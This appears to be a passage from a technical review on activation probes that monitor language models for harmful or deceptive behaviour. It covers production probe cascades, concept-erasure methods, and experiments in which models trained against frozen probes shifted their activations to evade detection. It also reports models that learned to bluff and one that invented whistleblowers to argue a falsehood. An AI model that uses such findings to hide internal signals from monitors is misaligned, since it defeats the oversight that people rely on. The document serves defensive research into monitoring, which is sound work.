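On three benchmarks of harmful image prompts, Sentinel raised no false alarms and caught 76% to 99% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. But the training task was easy. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 pleasant descriptions of home life. In Qwen3-4B, a probe at the first layer could separate the two classes well, which leaves little accuracy for other layers to add.

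Sentinel did much worse on Labelled, a more varied set of harmful and neutral texts. Its accuracy was about 84%, but a detector that flagged every text would do equally well because about 84% of the texts are harmful. On Qwen3-4B, Sentinel flagged almost every text. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall across the six models was only 5–26%. Using several layers did not make up for training data that differed so much from the test data.

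The choice of layers had a modest effect on accuracy, which fell from 0.932 to 0.903 when Liu and colleagues replaced the chosen layers with another group that had a similar pattern of correlations. This suggests the signal is spread over broad bands of layers, but it does not show how well the best single layer would have done.

### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have made different choices about layers. At Google, Kramár and colleagues read a single layer near the middle of Gemini and improved the probe in other ways. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens had a test error of 6.2%. This measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected, which passes activations through a small neural network and takes the highest average score from any ten-token window, had an error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used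 as a monitor that reads the text, had an error of 2.0%.

Most of that improvement came from attacks and long inputs that the simple probe handled badly. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long inputs, while the selected probe missed 3%. So a probe at one layer can improve a great deal without using other layers. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare their probes with every-layer probes, and nobody has published a test of the Google and Anthropic designs on the same data.

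When activations have 4,096 entries, each extra layer adds only about 8,000 operations per token to a linear probe, but it can make training harder. Kramár and colleagues found that, even with one layer, training on very long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the saved activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Saving activations from ten layers would take ten times the space. Cunningham and colleagues avoid saving activations by recomputing them during training, which they found faster than moving saved ones around.

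Anthropic's system also combines its probe with a separate language model that classifies the text. On the collected attacks, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and this text classifier's scores was lower than that between the scores of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the text classifier's also reduced successful attacks by more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers did. This fits the formula, in which a second detector with m = 2 raises recall to 60% at r = 0.2 but only to 41% at r = 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

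In production, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month of testing on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a large text classifier on everything. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

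Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the cases where the probe's score was intermediate. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

A second stage helps because the probe no longer has to meet a strict false positive limit alone. In the worked example, a single probe catches 37% of deceptive responses at 1% false positives. If it could send 5.5% of harmless responses to a second check, it would also send 66% of the deceptive ones. Averaging 16 probes with r = 0.8 raises recall only to 46% at the 1% limit. The second stage still has to identify the deceptive responses among those it receives, but its mistakes are likely to differ from those of another probe on the same activations.

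## Can a concept be removed from every layer, and at what cost?

If training could remove a signal from every layer of a model, adding more probes wouldn't help find it. Researchers in fairness, privacy and interpretability have tried for years to hide properties such as an author's gender from classifiers, often so that decisions about jobs or loans can't depend on them. Their work, called concept erasure, gives some idea of how hard it would be to remove a signal from every layer.

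### Removing, hiding and moving information

When a linear probe for gender stops working at some layer, the information may be gone, may be in a form no linear classifier can read, or may have moved to a new direction, as in the rotation example. Training different classifiers at the same layer helps tell these cases apart.

| What happened at the layer | Old linear probe | Refit linear probe | Refit non-linear classifier |
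|---|---|---|---|
| The information moved to a new direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| Only its linear trace is gone | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The information is gone | Fails | Fails | Fails |

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) grades monitors in a similar way and adds two levels: a probe at another layer and a separate model that reads the input or output.

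*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its hidden states do. Completely removing the concept would therefore end any behaviour that relies on it. To keep the behaviour when the probes no longer detect the concept, the model has to hide or move the signal.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which removes one linear classifier's direction at a time:

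1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the concept.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, using h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)w. Every new activation then has w·h′ = 0, so the classifier gives them all the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the new activations and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

In the toy reward-hacking example, the averages are (3, 1, 2) for cheating and (1, 2, 2) for honest work. If the second entry is so noisy that the first classifier relies only on the first entry, then w = (1, 0, 0). The projection sets the first entry to zero, so the averages become (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Another classifier can still use the difference in the second entry. Removing that entry as well makes both averages (0, 0, 2).

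Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, each of which represents one English word. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so much of the gender information remained in a form the linear classifier couldn't use.

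Because INLP needed so many rounds, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) argued that a single well-chosen projection is enough. They removed the direction between the two class averages, which in the toy example is w = (2, −1, 0). For the cheating average, w·h and w·w are both 5, so the projection subtracts w and gives (1, 2, 2). This is the honest average, which the projection leaves unchanged. On the GloVe vectors, this one step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less, though INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations.

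The disagreement matters for ensembles because the number of working probes is a poor measure of how hard a signal is to hide, at least within a single activation. INLP found a long series of working classifiers, all at right angles to one another, but one edit disabled nearly all of them. This suggests that the classifiers did not rely on independent copies of the signal.

### The equal-means theorem

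Belrose and colleagues proved that, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. One projection can therefore be enough if it makes those means equal.

If both classes have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, provided the loss is convex. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score on that class's mean activation, so both classes have the same average score. With a convex loss, a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average score (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every score with the shared average, which amounts to a constant guess, therefore cannot raise the loss.

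Equal means are also necessary. Start logistic regression with w = 0 and b set to the best constant guess, so that p equals q, the share of deceptive examples. The first training step changes w in proportion to the average of (y − p)h, which is

q(1 − q)(mean of deceptive activations − mean of honest activations)

Unless the means are equal, a small enough step in this direction lowers the loss, and the resulting classifier beats the constant guess.

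Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the means equal with the smallest possible edit. For two classes it takes the form

h′ = h − s(h)d

where d is the difference between the class means and s is a linear score whose average is exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other. The edit moves the two means together by exactly d, so they coincide. Many choices of s would work, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average.

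Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could then predict the person's gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A concept in one vector can therefore be hidden from linear classifiers with little loss of other information.

### What equal means leave behind

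The table lists four equally common activations with two entries each. The last column gives the score of a linear probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −1.

| Activation | Response | Product of the entries | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Deceptive | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Deceptive | 1 | −3 |
| (1, −1) | Honest | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Honest | −1 | −1 |

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so logistic regression can do no better than setting w = 0 and giving every point a probability of 0.5. But a classifier that multiplies the two entries separates the classes perfectly.

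A later layer can also turn this hidden code back into a linear one. Neural networks often use a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying this function to h1 + h2 and to −(h1 + h2), then adding the two results, gives 2 for both deceptive activations and 0 for both honest ones. If the layer writes that number into the residual stream, a linear probe at the next layer can read it.

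The example also shows that the theorem does not rule out every useful probe. With its threshold at 0, the probe in the table catches half of the deceptive responses and raises no false alarms. Its average logistic penalty is 1.00, worse than the 0.69 of a constant guess, so it does not contradict the theorem. Logistic regression would never choose this probe, but another search method might. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AUROC, which can differ from 0.5 for some linear scores even when the class means are equal. They also note that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser.

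Two classes can have the same overall mean and still differ greatly within subgroups. Suppose 80% of deceptive responses are about tax and 20% are about cooking, and the shares are reversed for honest responses. Along some direction, tax responses score 0 when honest and 3 when deceptive, while cooking responses score 5 when honest and 8 when deceptive. Both classes then have a mean of 4, but anyone who knows a response's topic can tell from its score whether it is deceptive.

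He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays that image models had converted into vectors. They used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a treatment for a collapsed lung. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The effect also appeared after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. A monitor that is given the task type could use this remaining information by setting a separate threshold for each type.

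### Erasing a concept at every layer

If a concept is erased at one layer, other layers can still carry it. Before LEACE, nobody could practically erase a concept throughout a language model, because the earlier method, INLP, removed too much else. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to hide parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues report that applying INLP to several layers would reduce a model's output to gibberish.

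Concept scrubbing fits a LEACE eraser to the input of the first layer and applies it immediately. It then runs the edited activations through that layer, fits a new eraser to the output, and continues this way to the last layer. The simpler method of fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could miss part of the concept, because each edit changes the activations at every later layer.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. For each model, they fitted the erasers on about four million tokens of text and measured the damage on another four million. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions at every layer as LEACE removes. They also tried SAL, an older linear method with the same guarantee but larger edits. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that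 uses only each token's frequency.

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
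| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing the concept from every layer with LEACE severely damaged the models' predictions. The typical probability that LLaMA 7B gave each byte of the true text fell from 62% to 30%, and three of the four Pythia models became worse than a predictor that ignores context. Erasing random directions barely affected the larger models, so the damage comes from the particular directions that LEACE removed.

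Erasing a concept at every layer can severely damage a model's predictions, but these figures probably overstate the damage from hiding something like deception. A model needs parts of speech to predict almost every word, whereas deception matters in far fewer places. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts. The erasers were also added after training, so the models had no chance to adapt. The damage depends heavily on the method too. SAL did much more than LEACE while giving the same guarantee, and a gentler method than LEACE might do less.

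The experiment also can't show how the performance loss grows with the number of layers scrubbed, because each model was scrubbed at every layer or not at all. In the closest comparison, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. This suggests that erasing a concept from a single layer can do little harm at some depths, but BERT is a different kind of model, so these results can't replace measurements of LLaMA or Pythia with only some layers scrubbed.

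### What happens when the model can adapt

Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model in training could get around linear erasure by encoding the concept non-linearly. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire found that an image model did so. They trained DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds using 2,066 images in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the background alone was enough to classify every image. They placed a LEACE eraser for the background at layer 9 and let training change all the model's parameters.

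At layer 9, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44, and a refit linear probe had 0.59. A non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

The explanation matches the four-point example. LEACE equalised the mean activations for land and water backgrounds, but the two groups still spread out in different directions around that mean. Later layers could convert this difference in spread back into a difference in means.

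Fel and colleagues also saw a concept move when they penalised the model for relying on the background, rather than erasing it. They measured that reliance along the direction that represented the background before training. The model came to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. Re-estimating the direction every 50 training steps kept the penalty aligned with it. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

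One version of the penalty also seems to have removed the concept completely. Applied at the last layer with regular updates, it made the average activations for land and water backgrounds merge within each type of bird. Even a refit non-linear probe then failed to detect the background. The form of the penalty mattered, because the model could reduce this one by shrinking the background signal itself. Under another version, the model stopped using the background but still represented it.

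The LEACE result is fairly encouraging for a multi-layer ensemble. Erasure made the signal undetectable to linear probes at layer 9, but a linear probe two layers later would have detected it. However, only one layer had an eraser. If every layer had one, a layer could still decode the hidden signal within its own computation and act on it without writing a linear version back into the residual stream. The experiment doesn't show whether training would produce this behavior, or how much accuracy the model would lose.

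### The cost of removing non-linear information

Removing only the linear trace of a concept leaves a signal that non-linear classifiers can find, so several groups have tried to remove all information about the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the concept. It shows that such an edit can preserve at most the information left in the original representation once the concept is known. If an activation carries 10 bits and the answer to "honest or deceptive?" accounts for one of them, at most nine can survive. An edit may not be able to reach that limit on real data.

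By this measure the unavoidable loss is small, but practical methods have lost much more. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods by training several non-linear classifiers on the edited vectors. On each dataset, even the best earlier method left the hidden attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. Their method, Obliviator, gradually changes the vectors to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also captures non-linear links. It brought the classifiers close to chance but lowered accuracy on the main task.

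A later method, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), discards less other information. It trains an encoder to produce a vector that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector plus the concept's label. If the decoder succeeds, the encoder can't have discarded much besides the concept. The table compares the two methods on the biographies, where the hidden concept is gender and the main task is to predict a profession.

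| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, encoder–decoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | About 56% (chance) | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, a better method kept profession accuracy 13 to 18 percentage points higher while leaving about the same amount of gender information, so much of the earlier loss in accuracy came from the method rather than from erasure itself. The loss also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more of the main task on vectors from DeepSeek and LLaMA than on those from BERT, and they attribute this to better separation between gender and profession in more capable models. If that pattern holds for deception, hiding it could reduce performance on other tasks less as models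 improve.

These results weaken but do not refute an earlier conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it would be intractable to hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation. The guarantee of Simai and colleagues assumes perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, which real training only approximates, and that the concept is unrelated to everything worth preserving. Tests with particular classifiers can't settle the matter either, because, as Belrose and colleagues note, a concept could in principle be encrypted within an activation so that no practical classifier would find it. All of these methods also edit a single vector per text after the model has finished processing it, so they don't show how much removing non-linear information at every layer would harm the model.

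### Training against a classifier

The closest precedent for training a language model against safety probes is adversarial removal. An encoder turns a text into a vector, which a main classifier uses for some task. A second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict a protected attribute from the same vector. The encoder is trained to help the main classifier and make the adversary fail. The adversary keeps training throughout, so it corresponds to a probe that is continuously refit.

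Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much such an adversary misses. They trained encoders on tweets to predict sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was also about 50%, so the attributes appeared to have been removed.

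Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and tweets they had used for the adversary.

| Main task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
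| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training hid some information about race but very little about gender or age. In the sentiment task, a classifier trained separately from the adversary did even better on tweets the encoder had never seen, reaching 59.7% accuracy for race. When the adversary scores 50%, the encoder may only have learned to defeat that one classifier. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never trust the adversary's score and should check it with a separately trained classifier.

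They also tried several adversaries at once, each with a different random starting point. The next table shows how accurately a newly trained classifier recovered the attribute. In the last column, race was correlated with sentiment in the encoder's training data, so using race helped the encoder predict sentiment.

| Adversaries | Race | Gender | Age | Race, linked to sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
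| 0 | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% | 58.6% |

Five adversaries hid the attribute best in all four cases, but in three of them, two adversaries hid it less well than one. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because sampling error alone is around half a percentage point with about 10,000 test tweets, and differences between training runs could add more.

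Using five adversaries instead of one lowered accuracy on the main task by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the balanced data and by 5.3 points when race was linked to sentiment. Training also became less stable. With five adversaries, the encoder made no progress on sentiment for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. This is some evidence that evading more classifiers at once is harder, though unstable training could cause the same failure even if a good solution existed.

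Adversaries that differ only in their starting points may all learn the same thing. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty that pushed three adversaries to use different features of the vector. They used tweets in which race was linked to sentiment, and averaged ten runs per method. They measured how well a linear classifier recovered race from the last hidden layer and from the model's output. The table also gives the difference between racial groups in the share of positive tweets the model classified correctly.

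| Training method | Sentiment accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 points |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 points |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 85.3% | 63.2% | 12.0 points |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 points |
| INLP | 68.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 points |

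Making the adversaries diverse gave fairer predictions and more stable training, but it barely reduced the information about race in the hidden layer, from which a linear classifier could still identify race about 84.5% of the time. Using more than three adversaries helped little more. Han and colleagues partly attribute the remaining information to the pretrained encoder beneath the hidden layer, which stayed fixed and already encoded race strongly.

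INLP hid race far better in the hidden layer but reduced the gap between groups much less. A probe's ability to detect a concept can therefore change separately from how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

In both studies, all the adversaries read the same vector near the end of the network. Adding more of them helped only a little, which suggests that redundant probes at one depth may also help little, but this is weaker evidence about probes at different depths.

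## When a language model is trained against its probes, does it behave better or does the signal move?

Elazar and Goldberg wanted their encoders to hide an attribute from a classifier. Developers who train a language model against a lie detector instead want the model to stop lying, and they want a probe to still detect any lies that remain. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether this works. The outcome depends mainly on whether the probe changes along with the model, and on whether its score enters the training loss directly or only helps to label the data.

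### Putting a probe in the training loss

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, describes the most detailed experiment, in which probes were the only source of safety training. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without the activation directions that produce refusals. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

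At each training step, the model responds to eight prompts of the harmful or dishonest kind and eight of the benign kind. A probe then scores every token of the responses, and a positive score s means harmful or dishonest. Each token adds a hinge loss:

penalty = max(0, 1 + s)

A token that scores 4 adds 5 to the loss, and one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5. A token that scores −1 or lower is safely on the harmless side and adds nothing, so the loss no longer pushes its score down.

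A model could lower the probe's part of the loss by losing its ability to write, so the loss has another term, the KL anchor. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The researchers multiplied the divergence by 16 for Mistral and Qwen, so this change would add 3.6 to the loss. For Llama they multiplied it by 4. They computed the anchor only on benign exchanges, so it doesn't penalize the model for changing its answers to harmful requests.

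The researchers compared a single probe with a set of 16 at the same layer. The set uses the any-probe rule, with every threshold at zero. During fitting, all 16 probes must pass each benign token, but only the probe assigned to a harmful token has to catch it, so the probes can specialise. In the main harmfulness runs, the 16 probes read a non-linear transformation of the activation, although a purely linear set gave similar results. The harmfulness probes all read layer 19. For dishonesty, the researchers summed the losses from probes at layers 20 to 35.

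The most important comparison was between frozen and updated probes. A frozen probe keeps its original weights throughout. To update a probe, the researchers ran a fixed set of labelled texts through the changed model after every training step and continued fitting the probe on the new activations. They also tried fitting a new probe from scratch each time.

### How a model gets past a frozen probe

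With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. StrongREJECT is an automated rating, from 0 to 1, of how much usable help a response gives with a harmful request, and the average score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe.

The models had mostly shifted all their activations in one direction. The toy probe from earlier, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, shows why that is enough to evade a probe. Suppose a harmful response produces the activation (2, 0, 2), which scores 4, and a harmless one produces (0, 1, 2), which scores −1. If training adds the constant vector (−2, 1, 0) to every activation, both scores fall by 5, to −1 and −6. The loss is now zero, but the harmful response still scores 5 points higher than the harmless one. Changing the probe's constant from −1 to 4 would restore the original scores. A later layer could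 subtract the vector, so the shift need not change what the model writes.

This pattern appeared in Llama. Over the first five training steps, harmful and harmless activations moved together along the probe's direction, and the harmful ones crossed the fixed threshold while the two groups stayed apart. Recall at that threshold collapsed, but the signal was as easy to read as before. A new threshold could largely reverse this form of evasion.

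Scores can also shift when nobody trains against a probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff, and used a probe to tell whether a problem's answer could be derived, with a positive score meaning that it could. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, the frozen probe's average score on problems with no derivable answer was between 2 and 13, so the original cutoff misclassified them. But problems with derivable answers averaged 22 to 27, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.92–0.99.

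Refitting a probe does not always fully correct for drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The performance of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refit at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. A decline of this size in a model trained against a probe could therefore be ordinary drift, so such experiments need the control model described earlier.

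### What changes when the probe is updated

A constant shift does not help a model against an updated probe, because the next refit adjusts to it. The model can still lower its loss by changing what it writes, and its behaviour did change. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests that the researchers had not used to choose when to stop training. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies an agreeable phrase as the start of the model's answer.

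| Probes used in training | Mistral, direct request | Mistral, prefill | Llama, direct request | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| One, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| One, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| One, refit from scratch | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Sixteen, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Sixteen, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
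| Sixteen, refit from scratch | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Updating the probe made a far larger difference than adding probes at the same layer. Sixteen frozen probes did no better than one. With updated probes on Mistral, sets of 1 to 64 gave nearly the same trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability, with only the set of 64 slightly ahead.

The models behaved less well than their low scores suggest. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained only placeholders. A large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as a numbered list with nothing beside the numbers. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but does not specify a good answer, so broken text satisfies it as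 well as a polite refusal does. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* emphasises the harmless reinterpretations and reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes, but it appears to be an earlier account of the same experiments, not an independent replication.

The models trained with updated probes also resisted GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. Their scores were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07–0.13 for Llama. When the researchers tried to remove refusal directions from these models, harmfulness changed by only −0.03 to +0.07, while it rose from 0.09 to 0.76 in the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. That test may not suit models that hardly ever refuse. None of the attacks took the probe training into account, so the researchers say the results cannot establish security.

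The safety was also easy to undo by accident. The probe training had suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing the ability behind it, and further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12.

### Honesty on MASK

The honesty results look better. The MASK prompts push a model to contradict beliefs that it states when asked plainly. In one, the user asks for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. Before training, Qwen3-14B wrote the article and invented whistleblowers to support it. After training, it objected that the dinosaur was real. The researchers saw no disrupted text on MASK.

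| Updated probes used in training | Share of MASK answers consistent with stated beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| Sixteen linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

General ability stayed close to that of the original model. The researchers measured honesty on only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points. They also used these same prompts to choose the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints, which tends to inflate the result. The rise from 0.47 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between one probe and 16 is less certain.

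The honesty experiment is the closest to a test of a multi-layer ensemble, because the model was trained against probes at 16 layers at once. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports no honesty run with a single layer or with frozen probes, so the gain could come from using many layers, from updating the probes, or from both. The harmfulness runs suggest that updating matters, but they used a different behaviour and different models.

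### Could a new probe still read the signal?

To check whether the signal was still there, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and reported the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model and property | Before training | After training with one updated probe | After training with 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
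| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Linear probes could still detect the property in the models. For harmfulness, new probes also recovered the signal at most of the other layers. The exception was the version that refitted its probe from scratch at every step, where some later layers became harder to read. Looking only at the best layer hides such losses. They are slight evidence that training can weaken the signal at some layers but not others, in which case a monitor that reads several layers would be useful.

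A stable AUROC does not make these probes good monitors. Under the bell-curve model used earlier to estimate the value of averaging, an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to a recall of only about 20% to 30% at a 1% false positive rate. The figures for dishonesty also come from an easy test, in which models had followed instructions to lie. On MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, a new probe's AUROC fell only slightly after training, from 0.73 to 0.69–0.72, but it was already lower than on the easy test.

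The main test used completions written in advance, not the trained models' own responses. It therefore shows that a trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when it processes text it didn't write, but leaves open whether a probe would catch the harmful responses that the model still writes. In a harmless dessert recipe by the trained Llama, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it could also mean that the probe reacts to alarming words whether or not the response is harmful.

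Fitting a new probe can also mislead because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out, a difference in AUROC between separately fitted probes for each condition may come from their training data instead of the model. One model had deception rates of 80.3% and 80.5% under two prompts, but the refit probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar deception rates, the AUROC of refit probes differed by a median of 0.335. The AUROC of a frozen direction differed by only 0.025 in the ten pairs where the comparison was possible. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers reduced this problem by using the same labelled texts before and after training.

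A large angle between an old probe and a new one is also weak evidence that the signal has moved, because many directions can separate the same two classes. In the harmfulness runs, the updated probes differed from the original ones by up to 90 degrees, which the researchers interpret as the model's representation rotating. But *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports that ten probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, which is an angle of about 76 degrees.

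### One probe or ten?

Wehner and Fritz used those ten probes to test whether diversity makes a monitor harder to evade. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond less toxically to toxic internet comments. Each probe was a logistic regression that read layer 20 and was fitted to 500 responses. They held two more probes out of training and fitted another two to the finished model.

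Their first method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The original model wrote five responses to each comment. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the response with the highest became the rejected one. With ten probes, they averaged the probabilities. For comparison, they also built pairs with a classifier that reads the text.

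| How the pairs were chosen | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic, so all three versions reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, probes worked better after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model can't tell preferred responses from rejected ones unless it preserves the features the probes use. Alternatively, training with the text classifier may have removed more of the obvious toxicity and left cases that are difficult for any probe to classify.

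The second method was supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments, with a frozen probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss. A developer might do this to let a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. With ten probes, the researchers used one at a time, switching to the next after a set number of batches.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
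|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

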